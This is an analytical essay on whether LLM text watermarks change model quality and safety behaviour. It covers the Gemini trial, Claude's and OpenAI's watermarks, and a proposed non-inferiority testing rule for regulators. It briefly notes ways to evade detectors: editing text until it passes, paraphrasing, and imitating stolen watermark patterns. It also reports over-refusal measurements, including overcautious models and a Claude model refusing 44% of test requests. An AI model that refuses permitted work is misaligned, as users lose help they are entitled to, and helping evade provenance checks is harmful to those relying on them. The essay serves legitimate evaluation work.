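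These FID scores are comparable only within a study, because FID depends heavily on the number of images and on what the researchers compare them with. *ShapeMark* (2026) reports a much higher FID, about 57, for a watermark that it describes as maintaining competitive quality. That doesn't mean its pictures are ten times worse.

To test how a watermark affects audio quality, engineers can measure how loud the recording is relative to the changes the watermark makes, or ask listeners to compare marked and unmarked versions. Software such as PESQ predicts the scores listeners would give. If the provider adds the watermark after generating the speech, the watermark may affect the sound but not the words.

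### Why the studies disagree

The type of watermark explains much of the gap between older and newer results. Ajith and colleagues tested biasing watermarks, which change a model's average answers by design, while Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, whose usual configuration does not. A watermark's strength also affects results, so comparing watermarks at their default settings can mean comparing a strong mark with a weak one. Ajith and colleagues avoided this by fixing the detection rate first, as Ye and colleagues did when they tested their repair.

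A test at low temperature can pick up a watermark's harmless changes in wording but miss a change in refusals that users would encounter at ordinary settings. Many benchmarks use a temperature at or near zero, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token. If a model has a 95% chance of starting with a refusal and otherwise starts with "Sure", the refusal's logit is 2.9 higher, so a green list that adds 2 to each green logit can't make "Sure" the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the same watermark nearly doubles the average chance of "Sure". At zero, it can still change "overcast" to "grey", because those two logits are only 0.4 apart.

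How much a change in wording matters depends on the task. There are many good ways to describe a holiday but only one correct date for a meeting, so a watermark that passes a test of writing quality can still fail a test of factual accuracy.

Results can also conflict because studies use different measures. Many developers test watermarks with perplexity, but Ajith and colleagues found that it could not predict losses on actual tasks. Reader preference ratings may not reveal a wrong date, and an accuracy score based on one answer per question cannot detect a loss of variety. A watermark could have no measurable effect on any of these tests and still cause a model to give nearly the same answer when a user presses "retry".

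## Evidence from Gemini, Claude and other products in use

Google tested its text watermark on live Gemini traffic, and users rated marked and unmarked answers almost identically. This is good evidence that the watermark didn't make everyday answers worse, but user ratings would barely change if rare harmful answers became more common. When Anthropic announced its watermark for Claude, it cited Google's trial and gave no figures from its own tests. OpenAI lets developers turn its watermark on or off, so outsiders can compare marked and unmarked answers from the same commercial model.

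### The live trial in Gemini

In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it was extending SynthID watermarking to text in the Gemini app and website, and said this would not affect quality, accuracy, creativity or speed. Dathathri and colleagues published the evidence for this claim in October.

Before the launch, the researchers sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They analysed about 20 million responses from the two groups. Users could rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers calculated each one's share of all the ratings.

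The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher, and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. These differences should be the same size because the two shares add up to 100%, so the mismatch is probably due to rounding. Both differences were well within the 95% confidence intervals, so chance could easily have produced them.

The trial has advantages over laboratory studies of small open models because it used a commercial model, the company's own software and key, and real users' questions. Because the split was random, difficult questions and hard-to-please users would have been about equally common in both groups. If the key had made Gemini's answers worse in general, the trial would probably have shown it.

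The smallest effect the trial could detect depends on how many of the 20 million responses users rated, which the article doesn't give. Assuming 70% of ratings are thumbs-up, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.04 percentage points if users rated every response and about 0.4 points if they rated only 1% of them.

### What user ratings can detect

The table applies those margins to three invented changes. It assumes that users are equally likely to rate any response, and that anyone who notices a bad one presses thumbs-down.

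| Change caused by the watermark | Rise in thumbs-down share | Would the trial detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals rise from 1% to 2% of responses | 0.7 points | Yes |
| Factual errors rise from 5% to 6%, and one user in ten notices | 0.07 points | Only with millions of ratings |
| Harmful answers rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 0.007 points | No |

User ratings are a reasonable check on over-refusal, since people notice when a chatbot refuses a request, but they often miss factual errors because a user who believes a wrong date has no reason to complain.

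User ratings are least useful for detecting harmful answers. Even if everyone who received one gave it a thumbs-down, a doubling in the rate of harmful answers would be too small to distinguish from noise. In practice, someone who asks how to break into a house and gets clear instructions may well press thumbs-up, so a watermark that made the model more dangerous could slightly improve its ratings.

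The sample was large enough for a direct count of harmful answers to reveal such a change. With 10 million responses in each group, a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would mean about 2,000 harmful answers instead of 1,000, and chance would typically move the difference by only about 55. Software could do the counting even if it made some mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, it would add about 10,000 false alarms to each group, but the extra 1,000 harmful answers would still be more than six times the normal variation. Dathathri and colleagues reported the ratings but no such count.

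The trial was also a weak test of variety, because the researchers split queries at random. If Gemini assigned each retry separately, a user who asked for a second answer might get one marked and one unmarked response, so users would rarely see the similarity between two marked answers.

#### The smaller test with human raters

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a test that other researchers can reproduce. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google, to 3,000 questions from the ELI5 ("explain like I'm five") dataset. They showed no significant preference for either version on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

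If every rater had picked a winner, a test of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points on the share preferring the marked answer, so it could rule out a clear preference but not a slight one. The questions were requests for explanations of everyday topics, so the test provides little evidence about refusals.

Google's claim about speed is easier to confirm. On the same model, the watermark increased the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

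Speed also gives companies a commercial reason to prefer distortion-free watermarks. Many chatbots use speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Each rejection slows generation. Dathathri and colleagues prove that one way of adding a watermark to this process leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, as long as the watermark preserves each token's average probability. However, this method may make the watermark harder to detect.

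### Anthropic's watermark for Claude

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. According to Bergmann, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 carried it by mid-September. Anthropic's help page now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several released before the European duty applied. The watermark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services.

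Anthropic says its internal tests showed no impact on "the content, level of creativity, or readability" of Claude's text. It doesn't say how many answers it compared, which models it used, or whether people or software judged them. Without these details, readers can't tell how large an effect the tests would have missed. A finding of "no impact" from 2 million answers would be far more informative than the same finding from 200.

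The word "content" could cover a lot, including whether Claude helps or refuses. But Anthropic reports no safety test in the post, and doesn't mention testing harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, or factual accuracy.

Anthropic cites the Gemini trial and the test with human raters as published evidence. The mathematics of SynthID-Text applies to Claude if Anthropic's software follows it exactly, but the trial results apply less well because Claude is a different model with its own key. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* adds that Anthropic hasn't published its settings or the probabilities Claude assigns to words, so outsiders can't check how closely the two systems match.

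Anthropic compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of a die. They start at a random digit and use the next one for each turn. The game plays out as it would with a die, but someone who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from.

The analogy describes a single answer well. It is less accurate for many answers, because each game starts at a new random digit, while a SynthID-Text watermark depends on the key and the last few words. For the analogy to match, whenever players repeated a short run of moves, their next roll would have to be the same as last time.

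#### Did the safety tests include the watermark?

Before releasing a model, the large developers test it for dangerous behaviour and publish the results in a document called a system card. Unless the watermark was on during the tests, the results don't describe what users will get. Anthropic doesn't state in its post or on its help page whether it ran its safety tests with the watermark on.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 and Opus 4.5 before it announced the watermark, and added the watermark to them later, so the safety results it published with those models almost certainly come from tests on unmarked text. The results could still hold for the marked versions, but someone would have to repeat at least some of the tests to find out.

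### The argument over quality

Some Claude users were angry when Anthropic announced a watermark for upcoming models, and Bergmann reports that people said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The first complaints are not evidence about the quality of watermarked text, because Anthropic had not yet released those models.

Technology writer Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a tool must not sacrifice "an iota" of clarity, meaning or quality to embed a hidden mark. Gruber accepts that a model can't spend unlimited time and money on finding the perfect word, but argues that those compromises give the user a faster or cheaper answer, while the watermark benefits someone else. Gruber also argues that synonyms aren't interchangeable, and that "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are different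 sentences even though they express the same general idea.

The essay explains watermarking through green and red lists and compares the effect to a coin that lands on one side 51% of the time. That describes a watermark that biases word choice. If Claude's watermark is distortion-free, as Anthropic says, it adds no bias on average, and this part of the objection doesn't apply.

#### Jalkut's reply

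The software developer Daniel Jalkut answered that a different source of random numbers need not make the writing worse. Keyvan quotes Jalkut's example of a random number generator that reverses the digits of every number it produces.

The weather sentence shows why this is harmless. Reversing the decimal digits of 0.37 gives 0.73, which changes the word from "overcast" to "grey". But reversing all the numbers from 0.00 to 0.99 only changes their order, so sixty of the hundred still give "overcast" and the odds stay at 60/40.

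Jalkut is right about a single answer, averaged over keys. But reversed digits are new each time, while the watermark's numbers repeat when the same words recur. Keyvan sides with Gruber for this reason, citing the loss of variety that Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Gruber's follow-up

Gruber (2026), in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, hoped that Jalkut was right but thought it "highly unlikely" for several reasons. The first is that developers add randomness to make prose better, and Gruber believes that randomness chosen for another purpose must make it at least slightly worse.

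This doesn't follow, because the likely quality of the words a reader sees depends on the odds of each word, whatever the reason for drawing the number. If the odds are still 60/40, the benefit of randomness remains.

Gruber holds that good prose should be as exact as code. Anthropic concedes that code generally carries less of the watermark because it often has to be exact. If a model's prose met Gruber's standard, one word would have nearly all the probability at each step, and the watermark would have little effect. When "leaped" and "jumped" are both likely, the model picks one at random with or without the watermark. The comparison with code is therefore a better argument against random sampling in general, which Gruber accepts, than against watermarking.

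Gruber also thinks that if quality really were unaffected, the companies would show examples to prove it. Dathathri and colleagues published the data from their test with human raters, including the pairs of answers, but those answers come from Gemma, and Anthropic's post includes no such pairs from Claude.

Gruber's last objection, which is separate from quality, is that a useful watermark is one anyone can check, while these depend on secrets that the companies keep. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, confirms that most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark in late November. Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organisations, as the Code allows. One reason to restrict access is that anyone with unlimited use of a detector could keep editing a text until the detector stopped flagging it.

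Gruber doubts that the watermarks will do much good even if they work, since a student who fears getting caught can use an unmarked model or paraphrasing software.

#### Which of these claims can a test settle?

A blind comparison of marked and unmarked answers can test whether readers prefer one or the other. Repeating the same prompts can test whether the marked answers are more alike than the unmarked ones. Either result will apply only to the model, key and settings tested.

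Because every measurement has a margin of error, experiments can show that any loss of quality from a watermark is probably smaller than some amount, but not that there is no loss. People would then have to decide how much loss is acceptable, and Gruber would accept none in a writing tool. Whether companies should mark text with secret keys is also a question of values, which quality tests can't settle.

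According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Dino Pedreschi, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code with Bontcheva, also thinks that quality suffers only in very short texts.

Bergmann argues instead that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with almost no controversy, although the service now has a billion users. This suggests that the watermark hasn't visibly damaged the writing. But most of those users probably didn't know about it and had no unmarked Gemini text to compare it with, so the lack of complaints can miss the same problems as the ratings.

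### OpenAI and the other signatories

In August 2026, OpenAI's watermarks mainly covered images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. On 5 October, OpenAI set out its plans for text in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The document also has a separate section on output quality, although the Code doesn't require companies to report on quality.

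OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, is called textGrain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge that OpenAI considers it to have "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID.

| Company | Text watermark | Where it applies | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website | Since 2024 |
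| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | New models since August 2026, with older ones added later |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for developers elsewhere in its service | Option open in October 2026, with the EU launch planned for the following weeks |

OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The Code starts to require a watermark at that length.

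Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list did better at that length, but on a much smaller model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, and that alignment training can increase that certainty further. This leaves fewer word choices for a watermark to influence, which could make large commercial models harder to watermark but also less affected by a watermark of a given strength.

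Microsoft, Meta and the French AI company Mistral have also signed the Code, which commits them to watermarking long free-form text. Meta's researchers developed the watermark that alternates between two keys. Neither the signatures nor the research shows which watermark these companies use in their products, or how it affects those products.

#### One region or the whole world?

Bergmann expected most companies to apply their watermarks worldwide, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI chose to start with users in the EU. Raschka had asked why Anthropic couldn't do the same, since software adds the watermark during generation and the model needs no retraining. A reader replied that the law can also cover Claude's output if that output is used in the EU. For example, someone in New York might use Claude to write a report for a client in Paris. The only reason Anthropic gives is that it lacks a durable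 way to limit the watermark by region, and it says it will keep looking at other approaches.

If Anthropic watermarked only European output, researchers could look for the watermark's effect by sending the same prompts from inside and outside Europe and comparing the answers. They couldn't make this comparison if the watermark were applied worldwide.

### What outsiders can measure

In outside tests, Goedecke and Turrado ran SynthID-Text on open models. Their results apply to the published method, so they can't show a problem with Claude's key or a mistake in Anthropic's software.

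A watermarked product is easy to test directly, but to isolate the watermark's effect, a researcher also needs answers from the same model without it. If Claude refused 4% of a set of harmless requests, for example, the cause could be its training, its instructions, the watermark or a mixture of these.

Some users may have tested older Claude models, such as Opus 4.5, before they carried the watermark. Those users could run the same prompts again and compare the number of refusals. This would be a useful check, but a difference might not be due to the watermark, because Anthropic may have changed other parts of the service in the meantime.

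Anthropic warns that for six older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may not be reliable at any temperature but the default. This suggests another way to test the watermark's effect. A researcher could lower the temperature from 1 to 0.99, which would barely affect the answers. In the refusal example, the chance of a compliant opening would fall from 5% to about 4.9%. If this change also switched the watermark off, the researcher could compare the same model's output with and without it at nearly the same temperature. The researcher would need access to Anthropic's detector to check, because "may not be reliable" doesn't mean that the watermark is always absent.

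Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can opt in to the watermark. A researcher could therefore send the same harmful and harmless requests to one model with the watermark on and off, and count the refusals and unsafe answers in each set. Mixing the two sets together would ensure that any other change to the service affected both equally.

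Verma and colleagues ran this experiment on small open models, and developers can now run it on a commercial one without OpenAI's key or any knowledge of how textGrain works. Developers would need to try several keys to find out whether an effect came from an unlucky one, and only OpenAI could provide them. The result might also differ in ChatGPT, where OpenAI adds its own instructions to each conversation. But if the watermark changed the refusal rate in the API, OpenAI would have good reason to run the same comparison in ChatGPT.

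## How a mandate could require evidence that behaviour is intact

A provider can comply with every marking law described so far without comparing its marked model with the unmarked one. A mandate could instead require the provider to show that the watermark makes the model worse by no more than a fixed amount. In the closest published proposal, Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched outputs, generated with and without the watermark, and to disclose how they configured it. They also call for accredited auditors and a shared test protocol.

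Their proposal mainly concerns quality and public trust, so it needs additions to cover safety. In their experiment, they dropped any prompt that led to a refusal or an empty reply in any run. This removed only four of 500 prompts on one model and makes sense when comparing prose, but a safety test has to count refusals.

### A rule in seven steps

The rule below combines matched outputs with the kinds of safety measure that Verma and colleagues used and a statistical test from medicine.

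1. The provider registers its prompts, its scoring method and the largest acceptable loss on each measure with the regulator before it runs the test.
2. It tests the product that users will get, with the same instructions, sampling settings, safety filters and watermark software.
3. It runs the same prompts with the watermark on and off and changes nothing else. A second unmarked run, with new random numbers, shows how much the results vary by chance.
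4. It repeats the marked run with every key it plans to use.
5. It measures harmful compliance, over-refusal, truthfulness, task accuracy and response variety.
6. It publishes the results, including any failures.
7. It repeats the test when the model, the watermark or a key changes.

Harmful compliance and over-refusal have to appear together, or a model that became overcautious, as Phi-3-Mini did, would seem to have passed.

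### Why outside audits can't replace the provider's test

Small software choices can change where a watermark acts. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same window of preceding tokens has appeared before, but the published software looks for earlier appearances only in the reply. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, changed the software to check the prompt as well. The watermark still worked, but it no longer affected a word that followed text copied from the prompt. Two companies could both truthfully say they use SynthID-Text when only one of them checks the prompt.

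Desyatirikov also tested Claude from the outside, by giving it sentences that ended in a 40-digit number and asking it to complete them with one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the last digit should shift the choice of fruit in a similar way across different sentences. In September 2026, the share of answers naming the fruit Claude Fable 5.1 chose most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The range was 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked.

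This may not be a watermark, even though it looks like one, because an unmarked open model, Qwen3-8B, had a range of 59 points in the same kind of test. Fable also refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others, so Desyatirikov reported the planned test as inconclusive.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's range had grown from 12 points to 47, and its pattern closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also listed by then, showed no such shift. Desyatirikov concludes that settling whether a watermark caused a change requires comparing a model with itself. A provider can do this by switching the watermark off in its own test, but an outsider had to wait for Anthropic to alter the product.

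If the matching patterns do come from the watermark, several Claude models probably share keys. One unlucky key could then affect all of them.

Providers also can't rely on results from another model. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, a very strong green-list watermark (δ = 5) raised the share of medical answers flagged for a risk of harm by 12.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. In three larger models, the share stayed within 2 points of the unmarked rate.

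Test results can also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after about a year. Nine measures of bias, taken together, had changed by more than chance would explain, although no single one had clearly changed. This evidence is weaker because no billing record confirms which model gave the first set of answers.

Between full tests, a provider could use a smaller test to help decide when to run another full one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that checks for a change as answers come in and ignores shifts below a chosen tolerance. It detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. A few hundred prompts would miss a small rise in rare harmful answers, so full tests would still be needed even if the smaller test found no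 change.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Anthropic cites Google's finding of "no statistically significant differences" between marked and unmarked Gemini answers. Data that yield such a finding are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one.

Suppose a company sends 500 harmful requests to each version of its model. The unmarked version complies with 5 and the marked version with 10. The company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in the compliance rate runs from a fall of about 0.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5.

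A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the tester assumes that the new version is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. For harmful answers, the provider calculates a 95% upper confidence limit on the increase and passes if the limit is below the margin. In the example, the limit is about 2.3 points, so the company would fail if the margin were 0.2 points.

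The two approaches give companies opposite incentives about sample size. A company that wants to report no significant difference can run a small test, because small tests rarely detect a difference. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample raises the upper limit of the confidence interval, which makes the company more likely to fail.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10 million answers in each group, a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 1.01% would be statistically significant, though far below a 0.2-point margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, faced this problem with more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reported the smallest margin the data could support.

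Nemecek and colleagues set their margins for equivalence before they ran their tests. They allowed perplexity to change by up to 5%, an AI judge to prefer the marked text in 45% to 55% of comparisons, and the share of correct programs to change by up to five percentage points. Llama's programming score fell by 3.1 points, which is within the margin, but the confidence interval extended just past five points, so the result did not establish equivalence.

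A five-point margin would be far too wide for harmful answers, since it would let a 1% rate rise to almost 6%. The regulator should therefore set the margins for safety, or at least approve them.

Margins are rare, even outside watermarking. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a model compressed to cut running costs was as good as the original, and none included a numerical margin set in advance.

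### How many answers a test needs

If the watermark has no effect, the number of answers needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the unmarked model's rate and d is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing a model that the watermark has not changed. The rates and margins in this table are invented.

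| Measure | Rate without a watermark | Margin | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 5% | 1 point | 5,900 |
| Failed tasks | 40% | 2 points | 7,400 |
| False answers | 10% | 1 point | 11,100 |
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 0.2 points | 31,000 |
| Rare, severe harm | 0.01% | 0.002 points | 3.1 million |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. In the last two rows, the margin is a fifth of the original rate, but testing for the rarer harm takes a hundred times as many answers. A regulator could accept a wider margin for rare harms. Ruling out a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would take roughly 124,000 answers per group, although the formula is less accurate with only about a dozen harmful answers in each.

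Mistakes by an AI judge can greatly increase the number of answers needed to test for a rare harm. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, false alarms will outnumber real cases by ten to one, and the test will need about 34 million answers per group instead of 3.1 million. It would take less work to keep the original test and have people check everything the judge flags, which would be about 3,400 answers per group.

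A harmless watermark is also more likely to fail by chance if it has to pass on five measures instead of one. If it has an 80% chance of passing on each measure and the measures are independent, it would pass on all five only about a third of the time. To raise that to 80%, the provider would need about 1.8 times as many answers for each measure.

#### Using the same prompts

The formula treats the marked and unmarked answers as two unrelated samples. Singh also gives a formula for paired results, which replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of prompts on which the marked and unmarked results differ. In the compression tests Singh analysed, pairing typically cut the number of test items needed to about a quarter.

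The number of prompts that pairing saves depends on how harmful answers are spread across requests. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, two runs will disagree on about 2% of requests and pairing will save almost nothing. If 2% of requests have a 50% chance and the rest have none, the runs will disagree on 1% of requests, and the provider would need about 15,500 prompts instead of 31,000.

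Providers should publish the disagreements between marked and unmarked runs on individual prompts, as well as the overall rates. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had identical scores, but in 128 of them the models got different questions right. A watermark could likewise leave the rate of harmful answers unchanged while changing which requests produce them. Two unmarked runs would also disagree on some prompts, so comparing them provides the baseline.

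#### Calculating probabilities instead of sampling

A provider can read its model's probabilities directly, so it needs less sampling for some measures. Desyatirikov did this with an open model, which removed sampling noise from the results. For each harmful request, a provider could calculate the probability of a compliant opening with and without the watermark. This would reveal even a tiny change in the opening, but the provider would still have to generate full answers to find harm that begins later.

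Response variety needs a separate test with many answers to each prompt. A watermark that reuses random numbers will almost certainly reduce variety, so this test needs a margin for how much loss is acceptable.

### Why one key is not enough

Answers generated with the same key are not independent, because they can share random numbers even when the prompts differ.

Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests on average, with the rate typically varying by 0.5 percentage points from key to key. A provider can measure one key's rate to within about 0.25 points by sending 31,000 different requests under that key. The next key's rate could still differ by 0.5 points or more, and another 31,000 answers under the first key wouldn't help predict it, because all the answers under one key count as a single observation of how the watermark behaves in general.

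*Beyond Point Estimates* covers non-inferiority tests for clustered data, which comes in related groups. A provider could treat the answers generated with each watermarking key as a group and estimate how much the groups differ. But users get answers from particular keys, and a good average doesn't show that every key is acceptable. If 20 randomly chosen keys all had acceptable rates, as many as 14% of all possible keys could still be unacceptable, at 95% confidence. The provider should therefore test each key it will use. It can compare every key against the same unmarked run.

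### When a proof could replace the test

A mathematical proof can cover behaviours that nobody thought to test, so a mandate should accept one where it applies. The tests that a proof can replace depend on the watermark.

| Watermark | What a proof can establish | What the provider still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | No measurable change in behaviour, even over many answers | The software |
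| Distortion-free for single replies | No change when averaged over keys | The software, the keys in use and response variety |
| Biasing | At most, a limit on the average change | All the measures in the rule |

Most watermarks now in use would not qualify for the first row. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) shows that a distortion-free rule for picking tokens preserves the probabilities across many answers if the software never reuses its random numbers. It also proves that the schemes it examined inevitably reuse them, given enough queries.

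A proof describes an algorithm, and a company runs software. An auditor would need to check several things in the code:

- how it generates its random numbers, and whether it ever reuses them;
- whether it applies the temperature and other sampling settings once, in the right order;
- which earlier text it searches for repeated windows;
- what it does when a user presses "retry" or the server generates several answers at once;
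- whether the audited version is the one that serves users.

The auditor could also run the watermark with a new random key for each answer. If the software is distortion-free, these answers will have the same probabilities as unmarked ones, so a reliable difference between the two would show that the software departs from the proof. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) offers statistical tests for comparing samples from two language models and evaluates how well they detect watermarking and compression.

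A single word choice is simpler to check. If the unwatermarked model starts a compliant answer 5% of the time, the model with a Gumbel watermark should also do so about 5% of the time across 10,000 random keys, give or take 0.4 points. A green-list watermark with δ = 2 would average 9.7%, a difference the auditor would easily notice.

### Where the test could fit in existing law

The signatories' task forces offer the quickest route in the EU. The European Commission planned to launch two in September 2026 to share good practice and advance the state of the art. Under the optional Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories can already help develop public benchmarks and reference datasets for marking. Without waiting for the Code to change, they could agree on a common set of prompts and a method for comparing marked and unmarked models.

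The AI Office could then endorse that method as a benchmark under Measure 4.2, after consulting the AI Board and the task force. Endorsement would make results easier to compare, but it might not make the behavioural part compulsory, because Measure 4.2 concerns only marks and detectors.

The Code's first two-yearly review is due by June 2028. Reviewers could restore the deleted clause on quality and functioning and attach the test to it. Because the Code can't add obligations to those in the AI Act, the test would probably have to be a measure that signatories are "encouraged" to take. Making it compulsory for every provider would require amending Article 50(2).

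Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A separate code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to comply. The AI Office could ask providers to run these evaluations with the watermark on and to repeat a sample with it off. A risk evaluation that omits the watermark is incomplete because the watermark is part of how the model produces text, even if a provider argues that it belongs to the surrounding software and not to the model.

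According to Uuk, the AI Office said in July 2026 that information about a model's use and behaviour after release can complement evaluations from before it. This could support repeat tests when a company adds a watermark to an older model. But the duty covers only large-scale risks, so it wouldn't apply to a modest rise in over-refusal or wrong dates. It also wouldn't cover smaller models.

China could require evidence that behaviour is intact without a new law, by specifying a test for its existing condition that hidden marks must not affect use. Models' compliance with harmful requests would probably need a separate safety rule.

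### Precedents in medicine

Regulators already use this kind of evidence for generic drugs. A manufacturer doesn't have to repeat all the original clinical trials. In a typical study, volunteers take the original and the generic at different times, and researchers compare the amount of drug in their blood. The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts to fall within 80% to 125%. A study with too few volunteers tends to fail because its interval is too wide.

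Sending one prompt to a model with and without the watermark resembles giving one volunteer both drugs, and both methods use a margin fixed in advance. However, blood levels are a well-understood substitute for a drug's effects, while no single measurement can stand in for a chatbot's safety and accuracy, so a watermark has to pass several tests.

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) describes an equivalence trial that compares a language model with human experts at classifying medical reports. It recommends this design partly because equivalence trials typically need smaller samples than trials meant to show superiority. That is true only if the equivalence margin is wide, and the margin has to be narrow for rare harmful answers.

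The FDA's treatment of AI medical devices is a better model for repeat testing. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI provider could likewise register its test and margins once, then replace a key or update its watermark as soon as the new version passes.

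### Objections to a behavioural test

#### Cost to small companies

About half of the Code's initial signatories are small, new companies, according to the European Commission. Many of them build on another company's model, and Measure 4.2 already lets them rely on that company's tests of its marks. A mandate could let them rely on that company's behavioural tests too, but a business that retrains the model or changes its sampling settings would need to test its own version.

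Generating the answers is fairly cheap. Two groups of 31,000 answers, at 500 tokens each, come to 31 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million, that costs $310 per key if the provider reruns the unmarked model each time. On the same assumptions, the test for rare, severe harm would cost about $31,000 per key, excluding the cost of judging the answers. A small company could run fewer prompts and report the smallest margin its data support. With 5,000 answers per group, that margin would be about 0.33 percentage points if both groups showed a 1% rate.

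#### Delay

Developers already run safety tests before releasing a model. If they run these tests with the watermark on, the main extra work is running the same tests with it off, which they can do at the same time. Urgent security fixes are a stronger case for flexibility, so a mandate could let developers release them after a short test and complete the full test within a few weeks.

#### Exposure of keys

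The provider can publish its results without revealing a key. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the provider could also disclose the watermark's strength, and any rule for leaving predictable text unmarked, without making the watermark easier to remove.

Publishing the answers themselves is riskier. Desyatirikov notes that research on detecting watermarks from outside can help people who want to steal them, which means learning enough of the pattern to imitate it. Large sets of matched answers might help them too, and some of the answers would contain harmful instructions. A provider could publish scores for the keys in use and harmless sample answers from keys it has retired. The regulator could inspect the rest in confidence, since the Act already protects trade secrets that authorities obtain during market surveillance.

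#### A pretext for not marking

A company that dislikes watermarking could run a poor test, fail it and claim that marking is unsafe. The rule should therefore distinguish a test that shows the watermark causes harm from one that is too small to tell. In the second case, the company would have to collect more data. Even proven harm from one watermark shouldn't end the duty to mark, because the company could try another key or a less distorting method.

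#### Unequal treatment of watermarks

Providers often change a model's instructions, compress it or adjust its sampling without proving that it still behaves as before. Some of those changes may affect behaviour more than a watermark does, which is a good argument for testing them too. But the law pushes companies towards watermarks, and users often can't turn them off, so lawmakers have a particular responsibility for the side effects.

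### What should follow a failed test

If the result is inconclusive, the provider should run more prompts. If one key fails and the others pass, it should replace the key and test the new one with prompts it hasn't used before. It must also report how many keys it tried, because a bad key can pass by luck. If 20 keys all make the model worse by exactly the margin and the tests are independent, at least one key will pass about 64% of the time.

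If most keys fail, the cause is probably the method or the software. The provider can look for programming errors, weaken a biasing watermark, leave the opening of each reply unmarked or switch to a distortion-free design. It could also generate several answers and use a reward model to pick one, but it must then do the same for the unmarked model in the comparison.

A new model should not go on sale with a watermark that has clearly increased severe harm. For a product already in use, the regulator could let the provider turn the watermark off for a fixed period and use logging or a visible label instead. The AI Act has no explicit procedure for this, although it requires marks to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". For smaller failures, such as a modest loss of variety, the regulator could keep the watermark on and set a deadline for repairs.
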